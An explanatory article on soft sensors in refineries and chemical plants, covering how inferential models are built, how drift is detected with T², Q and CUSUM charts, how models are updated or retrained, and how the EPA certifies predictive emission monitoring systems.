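# Soft sensors in refineries and factories, and what they teach about overseeing machine learning in physical operations

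## Soft sensors and how a plant uses them

A soft sensor is a mathematical model that uses quantities a plant can measure quickly to estimate one it cannot. Engineers also call it an inferential sensor or a virtual sensor. Refineries, polymer plants, steel works and cement works use soft sensors mostly to track product quality. Instruments for temperature, pressure and flow are cheap and give a reading every few seconds, as *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) explains, but measuring a product's composition usually requires a laboratory to analyze a sample.

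Many soft sensors serve distillation columns, which separate a liquid mixture by boiling point. A heater at the bottom of the column, the reboiler, sends vapour up through a stack of trays. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid, and part of that liquid, the reflux, flows back down. Light components leave at the top and heavy ones at the bottom. At the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava, a depropanizer column splits a mixture of nine light hydrocarbons, and the refinery wants to know how much of the main impurity is left in the bottom product. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues, 2021) used 32,061 sets of instrument readings and 181 laboratory results from more than two years of this column's records. Many plants take laboratory samples more often than this. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*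 (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) gives once per eight-hour shift or once a day as typical.

### From temperatures to a composition

At a fixed pressure, the boiling point of a mixture depends on what is in it, so the temperature on a tray carries information about composition. In a column that separates methanol from water, a cooler top means purer methanol. Operators already reason this way, according to *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022): they watch the tray temperatures, infer where the composition is heading, and adjust the heating and the reflux. A soft sensor turns the same reasoning into a formula. The one in service on the Slovnaft depropanizer is

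x = a₀ + a₁p + a₂T + a₃(Q/F)

where x is the impurity in the bottom product, p and T are the pressure and temperature at the bottom of the column, Q is the heat from the reboiler and F is the feed flow. To find the four coefficients, an engineer collects the past moments for which a laboratory result exists and picks the values that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. From then on the control computer can evaluate the formula at every new set of readings, and the plant has a running figure for composition between one laboratory result and the next.

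Pressure shifts boiling points too, and engineers often correct for it before they fit anything. On a second Slovnaft unit, which treats vacuum gasoil with hydrogen, the sensor in service has a single input, the pressure-compensated temperature (PCT):

1/PCT = 1/T + (R/H) ln(p/p₀)

Here R is the gas constant, H the heat of vaporisation and p₀ a reference pressure. The formula converts the measured temperature into the one the column would have at the reference pressure. The soft sensor is then a linear function of PCT, since the PCT formula already accounts for the nonlinear physics.

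### Building one

According to Lawrence and colleagues, a project usually begins with a panel operator, a process engineer, a control engineer and a project manager agreeing on what the sensor should do and how much money it should save. The engineers then choose signals and a time period from the historian, the database of past instrument readings.

Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Data Quality Over Quantity* that preparing the data often matters more to the result than choosing the algorithm. Their practitioners' guide, written partly from inside a Canadian refinery, relies more on experience than on controlled comparisons, but one of its examples, which goes back to a 1991 paper by MacGregor and colleagues, can be shown by reasoning alone. More reflux makes the top product of a column purer. If a controller or an operator raises the reflux whenever purity falls, the column's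 records will show high reflux alongside low purity, and a regression on them will give reflux a negative coefficient, as if reflux lowered purity. More data of the same kind only make the wrong sign look more certain. The regression's purity estimates may even be accurate as long as the same controller runs the column, but they fail when somebody changes the controller, and anyone who used the coefficient to decide which way to move the reflux would move it the wrong way. Avoiding this takes knowledge of the plant. Engineers check whether each loop was in automatic or manual mode, or they run a step test, in which they move one input on purpose and record the response.

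The next step is to clean the data. Mojto and colleagues removed the readings from plant shutdowns, which the operators confirmed, and then compared automatic filters for outliers. On the gasoil unit, this left 29,917 readings to filter. A filter based on Hotelling's T², a measure of distance from the centre of the data that allows for correlations, rejected 13,874 of them. Another filter, which first looks for the most compact core of the data, rejected 10,023. The unit had run in several distinct steady states, and a single average describes such data badly. Raising the T² filter's acceptance level from 99.7 to 99.9 per cent would have made the two results roughly match. Published studies often omit this setting, although here it determined whether nearly four thousand readings counted as normal operation.

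The engineers must also match each laboratory result to the readings from the moment of sampling, because the result comes back hours or days later. Many plants give the operator a switch to flip when taking a sample, so that the control system can store the time. According to Siang and colleagues, this goes wrong when someone flips the switch early or late, or when a long sample pipe still holds old material. The process itself also has delays. *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, by Kano and Ogawa, describes a soft sensor for a gasoline column at a Showa Denko plant in Oita, Japan. One of its nine inputs is the temperature at an upstream furnace four hours earlier, because material takes about that long to reach the column.

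Engineers leave out most of the available inputs because each one adds an instrument that can fail. The depropanizer had eleven candidate inputs, and the sensor in service uses three. For the gasoil unit, researchers worked with operators and managers to cut about 1,000 recorded signals to 30. Some fitting methods also help reduce the inputs. LASSO adds to the squared error a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which pushes weak ones to zero. Partial least squares (PLS) condenses many correlated inputs into a few combinations. Engineers usually try a linear model first, because it fits well in the narrow operating range of a plant that makes one product to one specification. Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2023) add in *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors* that linear models cost less to maintain and are easier to understand.

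The model then has to predict results it has not seen, and how well it does depends a lot on which ones. In the 2021 study, the researchers fitted each gasoil model on a random half of the records and tested it on the rest. They also fitted each model on the earlier half and tested it on the later half, which is closer to real use. The errors below are root mean squares in normalised units.

| Method | Random split | Later data |
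|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.086 | 0.184 |
| Principal components | 0.087 | 0.103 |
| PLS | 0.085 | 0.158 |
| LASSO | 0.086 | 0.145 |
| Subset selection | 0.086 | 0.190 |
| Subset selection with cross-validation | 0.087 | 0.182 |
| Refinery's one-input sensor | 0.105 | 0.114 |

Every new model beat the refinery's simple sensor on the random split, but only one did on later data, and three models' errors more than doubled. A random split puts neighbouring days in both the training and test data, which hides drift, the loss of accuracy as the plant, its instruments and its feed change. On the depropanizer, however, most of the new models beat the simple sensor on later data, by up to 18 per cent, though it performed better than they did when operating conditions changed near the end of the record.

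Engineers first load the model into the plant's control computer and compare its estimates with laboratory results for a while. If the estimates are poor, they look for failed instruments or plant upsets, and refit the model only if the inputs turn out to be sound. If the model keeps giving reasonable results, they hand it over to the panel operator, and it can serve as the measuring device in a control loop. In many plants, the operator then accepts or rejects each new laboratory result, and the control system uses the accepted ones for a bias update. It subtracts the model's estimate for the same moment from the laboratory result, smooths this difference, called the residual, and adds it to later estimates.

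### The layers of control

A soft sensor is added to a stack of equipment that was mostly there before it. The instruments and valves are at the bottom, and proportional-integral-derivative (PID) loops sit above them. Each loop compares one measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and moves one valve according to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes this layer as acting within seconds. Engineers then add conventional advanced controls, such as feedforward, which responds to a disturbance before it upsets the product.

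Model predictive control (MPC) works one level higher. It uses a model of the plant to predict how several variables will respond together, and chooses the next moves within stated limits. In Kano and Ogawa's example of a distillation column, MPC controls the purity of the top and bottom products by changing the setpoints of the PID loops that hold the temperatures at the two ends. MPC is profitable because it reduces fluctuations, which lets the column run closer to its limits. At Mitsubishi Chemical, projects centred on MPC improved energy use and capacity by 3 to 5 per cent on average.

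Around 2009, the company's Mizushima plant had 5,006 PID loops in 24 production units, more than 500 conventional advanced controls and 54 linear MPC applications. That is a ratio of about 100 to 10 to 1, so the sophisticated controllers depend on a much larger number of simple ones. Some of the MPC applications were large, though. One on the plant's olefins unit adjusted 283 variables to control 603.

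Operators supervise all of this. They set targets, take samples, and can override an automatic controller by switching it off or by limiting or replacing what it does. Alarms alert them when a variable has left its normal range. Planners allow for the possibility that an operator will respond badly. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Control systems*, puts the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at one in ten for a typical well-designed system, and at one in a hundred at best.

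For that reason, plants with serious hazards also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, which brings the process to a safe state whatever the ordinary controls are doing. HSE asks for this independence because the failure of a shared sensor or power supply can disable both the controls and the protection. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant in which one fault makes the reactor pressure gauge read 1.2 bar too low. The fault misleads the pressure controller, but the protective trips do not use that gauge and still act at the true pressure. The trips also have limits, because a damaged vent will stay mostly shut even when a trip commands it to open fully.

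### Three uses of an estimate

How much harm an error does depends on how the plant uses the estimate. In advisory use, the estimate appears on a screen and an operator decides what to do. An error then leads to off-specification product or wasted energy only if the operator acts on it, and an experienced operator can check the estimate against the tray temperatures. That check weakens as operators get used to relying on the estimate. Kano and Ogawa warn that product quality can fall when operators trust estimates blindly, particularly outside the operating envelope, the range of conditions for which the model is known to be valid. Running without an estimate also costs money. The Showa Denko column had to run with a wide safety margin because it had one laboratory result a day.

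In a closed loop, a controller acts on the estimate automatically, so an optimising controller tends to turn an error in the estimate into an error in the product. Suppose the estimate of an impurity is half a percentage point too low, and an MPC is pushing the column towards the limit on that impurity to save energy. The MPC will keep pushing until the estimate reaches the limit, and the real product will then be half a point over it, possibly until the next day's laboratory result. Some soft sensors switch between several linear models, and Mojto and colleagues (2023) note that a sudden jump in the estimate at the switch can destabilise the controller. Plants smooth their bias updates to avoid such jumps. Siang and colleagues judge that the production lost when a soft sensor is unreliable or unavailable can exceed the cost of slightly lower accuracy by several orders of magnitude, which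 is why plant staff tend to prefer a durable model to a more accurate one.

A soft sensor's estimate can also serve as a legal record. A predictive emission monitoring system (PEMS) is a soft sensor for stack emissions, and its output may count as evidence that a plant complies with its permit. If the estimate is wrong, the stack may emit more than the permit allows while the record shows compliance, or the company may have to answer for an excess that never happened. Such an error need not disturb the process or produce off-specification product, so someone has to check the estimate against a reference measurement to find it.

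### Four steps of capability

Soft sensors are the least capable of four kinds of system that matter for oversight. They produce an estimate and take no action. People can check the estimate directly against laboratory measurements, but only after a delay.

A model predictive controller (MPC) with a fixed model acts on the plant. Engineers build the model from plant tests, which can take two weeks, and write down the controller's limits explicitly, so they can inspect the model and the limits before switching the controller on. According to Kano and Ogawa, an MPC can keep a plant stable even when the model's parameters are wrong by about 50 per cent.

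A reinforcement-learning policy is a rule for choosing actions. An algorithm learns the rule by trial, in a simulator or on recorded or live data, seeking a high score on a stated reward. An MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step, whereas most of a policy's computing is done during training, so the trained policy can choose an action for the plant's current state almost instantly. Lawrence and colleagues point out that limits on temperatures or pressures, which matter for safety, are straightforward to impose in an MPC, but that methods for imposing them on a learned policy were still immature when they wrote. An engineer generally has to run the policy to find out what it will do in a given condition.

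A language-model agent can plan and use tools. *OperAItor* places one above the PID loops, alarms and trips of a simulated plant. The agent receives statistics on abnormal behaviour, forms a diagnosis, looks up the equipment involved and proposes the sort of command an operator would give, such as starting a standby pump or cutting throughput. In most configurations a separate check can reject the proposal before it reaches the plant, and the agent cannot change or bypass a trip. *From Detection to Action* (2026) also has agents call tools to test an action before carrying it out. Commercial products have so far been introduced to help staff. The system in Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* (September 2026) detects problems and assists the people who fix them. Reinforcement-learning policies and language-model agents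 are both learned controllers, since both learn how to choose actions through training, but the agent's choices are much wider. A policy usually adjusts a few settings that its designers picked in advance, while an agent can combine equipment changes, new setpoints and production cuts into a plan that nobody wrote beforehand.

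## Statistical theory of drift and its detection

A soft sensor that once worked well can go wrong because the plant moves outside the operating range covered by the training data, because the relation between the inputs and the product changes, or because an instrument fails. A new feed may make a column run hotter than it ever did in the training data. As a catalyst ages or a heat exchanger fouls, the same temperatures correspond to a different composition. A faulty thermometer gives a wrong input to a model that is still sound. Engineers need to know which has happened, because they should refit the model when a catalyst has aged but not when a thermometer has broken.

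The Funatsu Laboratory, a research group at the University of Tokyo, sorts the resulting errors by how they look on a plot of concentration against temperature. The points may shift sideways, shift up or down, or fall along a line with a new slope. If the relation is linear, adding a constant to the estimate corrects a shift in any direction but not a change in slope.

Some of these changes leave no trace in the fast instruments, and a little probability shows why. The plant's records follow a joint distribution

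p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

where x stands for the inputs and y for the quality that the model estimates. The fast instruments supply only values of x. A hotter feed changes p(x), so it shows up once there are enough readings. Catalyst ageing changes p(y | x). If it leaves p(x) as it was, any test that uses only the inputs is exactly as likely to raise an alarm after the change as before it, however many readings it uses. Only reference measurements of y can reveal the change. Real plants are sometimes luckier, because operators may raise the temperature to make up for a tired catalyst, and that does alter the inputs. A failed input instrument is detectable without a laboratory result if other instruments measure something closely related.

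### T² and Q

From its few combinations of inputs, t₁ to t_R, a PLS model can rebuild an approximate value x̂ for every input. Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues (2003), in *Integration of Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring*, use two statistics to judge whether the current readings resemble the training data:

T² = Σ tᵣ² / sᵣ²

Q = Σ (xₚ − x̂ₚ)²

Here sᵣ² is the variance of tᵣ in the training data. T² grows when the inputs move together in the usual way but further than usual, and Q grows when they stop moving together in that way.

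For example, the readings x₁ and x₂ from two neighbouring tray thermometers might each be scaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and have a correlation of 0.9. A model that keeps only the combination t = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 rebuilds each reading as the average of the two. This gives T² = (x₁ + x₂)²/3.8 and Q = (x₁ − x₂)²/2. If the data are normally distributed, 99 per cent of ordinary readings have a T² below 6.63, and 99 per cent have a Q below 0.66.

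| Situation | x₁ | x₂ | T² (limit 6.63) | Q (limit 0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column runs far hotter than usual | 3 | 3 | 9.47 | 0 |
| First thermometer reads 1.5 too high | 1.5 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.13 |
| Upstream catalyst has aged, temperatures ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0 |

The faulty thermometer's reading would look normal on its own, and only comparing it with its neighbour's reveals the fault. The aged catalyst changes neither statistic.

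Neither statistic measures the error of the estimate. As Kamohara and colleagues point out, an "abnormal" value means only that conditions differ from those in the training data. On their ethylene column at Showa Denko, better control moved the column to a new operating point and raised T², but the estimates stayed accurate. False alarms are also frequent. With a 99 per cent limit and a reading every five minutes, each statistic exceeds its limit by chance about three times a day, so it makes sense to wait for several high values in a row.

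Q also depends on having spare instruments. If a soft sensor has a single input, like the refinery's own sensor on the Slovnaft gasoil unit, there is nothing to compare the input with, and Q is always zero. Using fewer inputs therefore reduces the chance of noticing that one has failed. A plant can avoid this by computing Q over a wider set of instruments than the estimate uses.

Other tests on the inputs have the same limitation. *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*, a 2025 review by Cao, Wang and colleagues, mentions the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a way to detect drift and trigger an update. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of old and new data. When applied to one input at a time, it can also miss a change in how two inputs move together, which Q would detect.

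### Control limits and cumulative sums

Once a laboratory result arrives, the plant can check the estimate directly by computing a residual. Let z be the residual divided by its standard deviation in normal operation. The simplest check, a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when z is above 3 or below −3. If the residuals are normally distributed and the model is unbiased, this happens by chance with probability 0.0027, or once in 370 samples on average.

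Suppose the model develops a constant bias of one standard deviation. The next z then exceeds the limit only if ordinary noise adds two more standard deviations in the same direction. The probability of that is about 0.023, so the average wait is 1/0.023, or about 44 samples. The wait varies widely. Run lengths on this chart follow a geometric distribution, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a software vendor's guide, explains, so one time in ten the chart will not have signaled after 100 samples.

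The Shewhart chart is slow because it forgets each residual as soon as the next one comes in. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) keeps the evidence. It consists of two running totals, one for each direction:

C⁺ₙ = max(0, C⁺ₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

C⁻ₙ = max(0, C⁻ₙ₋₁ − zₙ − k)

The chart signals when either total exceeds h. The allowance k pulls the totals back towards zero when there is no bias, and the reset at zero stops old good results from offsetting new bad ones. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) derives the method from a sequential likelihood-ratio test. For normal residuals, each new z adds δ(z − δ/2) to the log odds of a bias of size δ. Summing z − δ/2 therefore accumulates the evidence, so the best allowance is k = δ/2, which is 0.5 for a bias of one standard deviation.

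Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an example with ten simulated samples from a stable process, followed by ten from a process whose mean had risen by about 0.45 standard deviations. No standardised value went above 2.90, so a three-sigma limit never signalled. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 5.597 stood at 1.57 when the shift began and passed its limit three samples later. Such early detection was lucky, since the average delay for a shift of that size with those settings is about 22 samples.

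The delay for the standard settings, k = 0.5 and h = 5, follows roughly from the definition. A bias of one adds 0.5 to the total per sample on average, and so takes about ten samples to reach 5. Bourazas gives a closer approximation, due to Siegmund, for the average run length of one of the two totals:

L ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / 2k², with b = h + 1.166

Without a bias, the formula gives a false alarm about every 938 samples for one total and about every 469 for two running together. For a bias of one, k − 1 = −0.5 replaces k in the formula, which gives a detection delay of 10.3 samples. The software calculation in JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* gives 465 and 10.38, so the approximation is close.

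In days, for independent samples and a bias of one standard deviation, the averages are these:

| | One sample a day | Three samples a day |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limit: delay | 44 days | 15 days |
| Three-sigma limit: time between false alarms | 370 days | 123 days |
| CUSUM: delay | 10.4 days | 3.5 days |
| CUSUM: time between false alarms | 465 days | 155 days |

A plant with three samples a day could instead average them and apply the three-sigma limit to the average. Averaging cuts the noise by a factor of √3, so the same bias equals 1.73 standard deviations of the average. The delay falls to about ten days, and false alarms still come once in 370 days.

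According to JMP, a Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits takes an average of 155 samples to detect a bias of half a standard deviation, while a CUSUM takes 38. Above about 2.5 standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is faster because it can signal on one large residual, while the CUSUM may need two or three. Plants can run both charts to detect small and large biases quickly.

A plant can also detect a bias sooner by accepting more false alarms. Lowering h to 2.225 cuts the delay for a one-sigma bias to about five samples, but then a false alarm comes every 25 samples. Right after a restart or a refit, when an error is most likely to be present from the first sample, the plant can instead start both totals at h/2. This cuts the average delay from 10.38 samples to 6.35, according to SigmaXL, and the time between false alarms drops only to 430 samples. This head start does little for a bias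 that develops months later.

Apart from such tradeoffs, there is little room to improve detection. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that, for a given false-alarm rate, no chart detects a shift of δ faster than a CUSUM with k = δ/2. At about one false alarm in 465 samples, a plant should therefore expect to need around ten laboratory results to detect a one-sigma bias, whatever software it uses.

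All these figures assume that successive residuals are independent. Residuals from a plant are often correlated, because the same tank of feed can affect several samples in a row. In Bourazas's example, a CUSUM designed for one false alarm in 200 samples gave one in 38 when successive values had a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to fit a time-series model to the residuals and chart its prediction errors. This restores the false-alarm rate but weakens the signal, because the model treats part of a lasting bias as ordinary correlation between samples. With a correlation of 0.5, a one-sigma bias shrinks to 0.58 standard deviations of the prediction errors, and the standard CUSUM then needs about 28 samples to detect it. At three samples a day, that takes more than nine days, compared with 3.5 days in the table.

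### What a large residual means

An alarm from either chart shows that the estimate and the reference measurement disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Kamohara and colleagues use T² and Q to decide. If the residual is large while conditions match the training data, they attribute the error to the analyser. *Soft Sensor Model Maintenance*, a study by Chen, Castillo and colleagues with Dow Chemical, instead treats a persistent mismatch under normal conditions as a sign that the process has changed and the model needs an update. It assumes that the laboratory is right because errors there are hard to identify.

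Kamohara's rule is correct if p(y | x) has not changed, and Chen's is correct if the reference measurement has not changed. A plant that follows Kamohara's rule will send a technician to repair a working analyser when the catalyst ages, and one that follows Chen's will refit a good model to a faulty analyser's readings. Distinguishing the two cases requires more evidence on y, such as a repeat analysis of a kept sample or a result from a second method.

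### Bias updates and what they hide

In a bias update, if r is the latest reference measurement minus the uncorrected estimate, the new correction is

b_new = b_old + λ(r − b_old)

with λ between 0 and 1. After a sudden error of size d, the part still uncorrected after n laboratory results is d(1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.3, 17 per cent remains after five results. A larger λ works faster but lets in more laboratory noise: at λ = 0.3 the correction itself has a standard deviation of 0.42 times that of a single residual, and at λ = 1 it carries the full noise of the latest result. A single bad result that is off by five standard deviations would shift the estimate by 1.5 at λ = 0.3.

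A bias update assumes that the error is the same everywhere. Suppose the true effect of one degree on the impurity falls from 0.10 to 0.08 percentage points. The update will correct the estimate at the present temperature, but if the column temperature then changes by ten degrees, the estimate will be wrong by 0.2 percentage points until new laboratory results come in.

Okada (2012) describes the time-difference model as a way to save the effort of updating. The model predicts the change in quality since the last reference measurement from the change in the inputs, then adds it to that measurement. For a linear model, this amounts to a bias update with λ = 1, except that engineers fit the coefficients to differences. It therefore tracks slow changes well, but it also carries the full error of each laboratory measurement into its predictions.

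Constant correction can also hide a failing instrument. Suppose an input thermometer drifts so that the error in the uncorrected estimate grows by 0.1 standard deviations a day, and the plant takes one sample a day and uses λ = 0.3. The correction lags behind the drift, and the remaining error settles at 0.1/0.3, or a third of a standard deviation. A chart of the corrected residuals with a three-sigma limit takes more than 200 days on average to signal an error that small, but after 60 days the thermometer's fault has already shifted the uncorrected estimate by six standard deviations. The corrected product estimate looks accurate throughout, but the same thermometer may also feed a control loop or an alarm.

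The control system already stores the correction b, so monitoring it requires no new measurements. In this example, b passes three standard deviations after about 32 days, while a CUSUM on the uncorrected residuals would signal after about 15. Plants that update automatically therefore need to limit the total correction as well as the remaining error, and they need a person to look for the cause when the correction reaches its limit. A model that has degraded unnoticed makes that search harder because, as Kaneko and Funatsu observe in *Adaptive Soft Sensor Model Using Online Support Vector Regression*, it obscures the reasons for abnormal situations.

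### Recursive and just-in-time models

Recursive refitting changes the coefficients too. In recursive PLS, the computer keeps two running tables, one of how the inputs vary together and one of how they vary with the product. At each new laboratory result it multiplies the old tables by a forgetting factor and adds the new sample:

(XᵀX)ₙ = λ(XᵀX)ₙ₋₁ + xₙᵀxₙ

(XᵀY)ₙ = λ(XᵀY)ₙ₋₁ + xₙᵀyₙ

It then computes new coefficients from them. Here λ is the weight on old data, not on new data as in the bias update. With λ = 0.9, a sample's weight falls to a tenth after 22 more samples.

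The method learns from every sample, including a mislabelled one or one taken during an upset. Its coefficients also become less reliable when the plant runs steadily. For a single input with a true slope of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and λ = 0.9, the slope's standard error is about 0.11 while the input's standard deviation is 1. If good control cuts the input's standard deviation to 0.1, the standard error rises to 1.15 and the fitted slope is negative about one time in five. The sensor's estimates still look fine, because a wrong slope hardly matters while the input stays still. They fail when operating conditions next change, which is when people need them most. Feedback can also give a coefficient the wrong sign, as in the reflux example.

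Recursive models also handle sudden changes poorly. Kim (2014), in *Statistical Modeling Method for Efficiency Improvement of Industrial Processes*, notes that after workers replace a catalyst or clean a unit, the recent samples that these models weight most heavily no longer resemble current operating data.

Just-in-time models weight past samples directly by their similarity to the current inputs. For each estimate, the computer measures the distance from those inputs to every sample in a database, fits a small local model that gives nearer samples more weight, and discards the model after one use. Kim argues that such models can follow abrupt changes as well as gradual ones. They can also handle curved relationships, because a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve well.

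The method finds similar past conditions by comparing inputs, so it can handle an abrupt change only if the plant's new state shows in the inputs and the database holds something like it. If a catalyst has aged with no visible effect on temperatures, the nearest stored samples date from before it aged, and the model predicts what the plant would have produced then. Chen and colleagues add that a local model cannot reproduce behaviour that is absent from the database. For similar reasons, Kim advises keeping densely spaced samples of any age for a strongly nonlinear process that stays constant, and recent samples for one that changes over time. A plant with a nonlinear process and a changing catalyst needs samples that are both densely spaced and recent, which are hard to get at one sample a day.

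These adaptive models also raise a problem of trust. Okada warns that an updated model suits only a certain period of operation, so operators have to check its accuracy and its input–output relation over a long time before they rely on it. This takes a lot of work in a plant with many soft sensors, and a model that updates with every sample keeps changing while operators check it.

### Scheduled and triggered retraining

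A plant can instead leave the model fixed and rebuild it occasionally. Rebuilding on a regular schedule is easy to manage and gives engineers time to inspect each new version. But if a change can come at any moment, the wait for the next rebuild will average half the interval, or three months when rebuilds are six months apart, and many rebuilds will replace a model that was still good.

Triggered retraining begins only when there is evidence that the model needs it. In the Dow study, Chen and colleagues used a Kalman filter to estimate, after every laboratory result, which coefficients would fit recent data. An index measures how far these estimates are from the coefficients in use. When the index stays above its limit for a set number of consecutive samples, the system prepares to retrain, but it holds off if T² or the squared prediction error (also called Q) is above its own limit. To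 retrain, it combines 20 new samples with 20 spread evenly over the old training data, so that the new model still reflects the plant's earlier behavior.

The test covered three distillation columns with a laboratory result about every six hours. The model used four of 61 available inputs and learned from 735 samples. Over the next 750 samples, to May 2013, the results were:

| Method | Root mean square error | Mean percentage error |
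|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.750 | 15.8% |
| Triggered retraining (10 updates) | 0.644 | 12.9% |
| Recursive PLS (update at every sample) | 0.630 | 11.6% |

Recursive PLS was slightly more accurate, but its coefficients swung widely and changed sign, which made no physical sense. The ten-update model has slightly more error, but engineers can check it. The researchers chose both the 20 samples and the forgetting factor of 0.9 by trying several values and keeping the best, so a plant that has to choose in advance may do worse with either method. The hold worked as intended once, between about the 140th and 160th samples, when the index was over its limit but the model was left unchanged because the process was abnormal.

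Blocking updates when T² is high has a drawback that this test did not show. A permanent move to a new feed or operating point also raises T², so the rule blocks the update just when it is needed. T² alone does not distinguish a fault from a new normal condition, so somebody who knows why the plant changed has to decide which it is.

Collecting the samples also takes time. With one sample a day, a CUSUM needs about ten days to detect a one-sigma bias, and collecting 20 samples from the new condition takes 20 days. The two periods can overlap, because engineers can estimate when the change began from the last time the running total was zero, and count the samples since then toward the 20. Even so, the old model stays in service for about three weeks after the change.

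Other triggers differ mainly in what they monitor. Li and Dai (2021), in *Adaptive Soft Sensor Modeling Method for Time-varying and Multi-Dimensional Chemical Processes*, apply a t-test to the prediction errors in a moving window. Cao, Gopaluni and Cao (2022), in *Soft Sensor Change Point Detection and Root Cause Analysis*, look for sudden breaks in a soft sensor's predictions and suggest that a break may mean the model needs rebuilding. They tested this on six months of data from a catalytic cracking unit at the Parkland refinery in Burnaby, Canada, and traced the breaks to particular inputs. The diagnosis is useful, but the trigger is weaker than one based on prediction errors, because a good soft sensor's predictions should jump when the product really changes, and an outdated model's predictions can stay smooth even though p(y | x) has changed since it was trained.

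When a soft sensor is part of a closed loop, how much mismatch is acceptable also depends on the controller. Zhai and Shardt propose an index for this based on small-gain theory, which gives conditions under which a feedback loop stays stable despite errors in its model. This kind of trigger tests whether the loop still performs acceptably, so it could leave alone a model whose small errors are harmless.

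### Choosing inputs that stay reliable

Recent work tries to build models that need fewer repairs by choosing inputs for stability. The 2025 review by Cao and colleagues defines stability using the root mean square error in each operating condition. The average of these errors measures the model's accuracy, and their standard deviation measures how much that accuracy varies between conditions. The review recommends inputs that cause changes in the product over inputs that are only correlated with them, because causal relations tend to hold when conditions change. It also notes that methods for finding causes in plant records rely on assumptions that may fail. Some methods assume that the data include every common cause, which is often unrealistic.

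*Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling* (Chen, Li and Zio, 2026) tested the idea on a debutanizer, a column that removes butane from naphtha. The method relies on a result about dynamic systems, which implies that if a variable influences the butane content, the history of the butane content contains information about that variable. The method takes short runs of butane readings, finds similar runs elsewhere in the record, and uses them to reconstruct the variable's earlier values. The better the reconstruction, the stronger the presumed influence. The method repeats this for many time delays and keeps the inputs and delays that give the lowest error on validation data. A second version removes influence that passes through other variables.

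They tested on the last 598 of 2,194 samples and moved the boundary between training and validation data to see how much the result depended on it. The first version cut the average root mean square error by 6.5 per cent compared with choosing inputs by plain correlation, the best existing method tested. The second version was slightly less accurate on average but cut the worst-case error by a further 5.9 per cent. Random forests, which rank inputs without any causal claim, gave the steadiest results, so the trial does not show that causality produced the stability.

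In the trial, the method detected almost no influence of pressure on the butane content, although pressure should affect it strongly. The controls had probably held the pressure nearly constant. A model that omits pressure will do well until somebody changes the pressure setpoint. Causal direction is also an awkward guide in distillation, where a tray thermometer is useful because composition determines the boiling point. A model's stability depends on the physical relation staying the same, whether the input is the cause or the effect. An engineer can often judge that better from the physics than from a record in which the input barely changed.

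### When reference measurements are rare

The Slovnaft depropanizer had a laboratory result about once every four days. At that rate, a CUSUM takes about six weeks on average to detect a one-sigma bias, and a three-sigma limit takes about six months. Collecting 20 new samples for a refit takes 80 days. A fault that begins and ends between two samples never appears in the residuals.

Small samples also make the limits uncertain. An engineer who estimates the standard deviation of the residuals from 20 results will typically be off by about 16 per cent. If the estimate is too low by that much, the three-sigma limit gives a false alarm about every 100 samples instead of the expected 370. An estimate that is too high delays the detection of real biases.

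Frequent temperature readings cannot make up for scarce lab samples, because they carry no information about a change in p(y | x) that does not affect the temperatures. The problem is worse outside the operating envelope, where the training data put no bound on the error and T² can show only that the plant has left the envelope. The delay calculations also assume that the bias is independent of how the plant is run, which may not hold when an optimising controller acts on the estimate. A plant can still improve detection by taking extra samples when they are most informative, such as after a catalyst change, a cleaning or a new feed, or when T² stays high. Three extra results in the day after a catalyst change can reveal a large error within hours, but a one-sigma bias will still take about ten results to establish.

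## Tests and rules a model must meet before a plant relies on it

Plants use control charts to monitor a model already in service, but first somebody has to decide that the model is good enough to use. For most soft sensors, the plant decides. When an estimate counts as legal evidence, a regulator sets the test. The most detailed public example is Performance Specification 16, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 2009 for predictive emission monitoring systems (PEMS). The current text is in *Appendix B to Part 60* on eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

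Companies usually measure their stack gas with a continuous analyser. They can ask EPA to accept a predictive emission monitoring system (PEMS) instead, which may cost less to install and run. EPA's tests are stricter for a PEMS used to determine continually whether the plant is within its limit (a compliance PEMS) than for one used only to flag periods of excess emissions.

### The declared operating envelope

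Before the test, the company lists the model's inputs with a minimum and maximum for each. It has to support these ranges with development data, vendor information or engineering calculations. If it can't, EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023) limits the ranges to those the inputs covered during the certification test. The company also has to show how the model works by providing the paired data behind a regression or the assumptions behind a physical model. The company may burn only the fuels that the tests or the model's training covered. It can't control the weather during a test, so it has to calculate the effect of humidity and extrapolate it to future conditions.

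Emission figures from outside the envelope do not count as evidence of compliance, and the PEMS must alert the operator when an input leaves its range. EPA classes a working thermometer as "defective" while its reading is outside the envelope. A refinery that sees a high T² may simply treat the estimate with more caution, but a plant with a PEMS ends up with a gap in its legal record, so it has a reason to stay inside the envelope or extend it properly.

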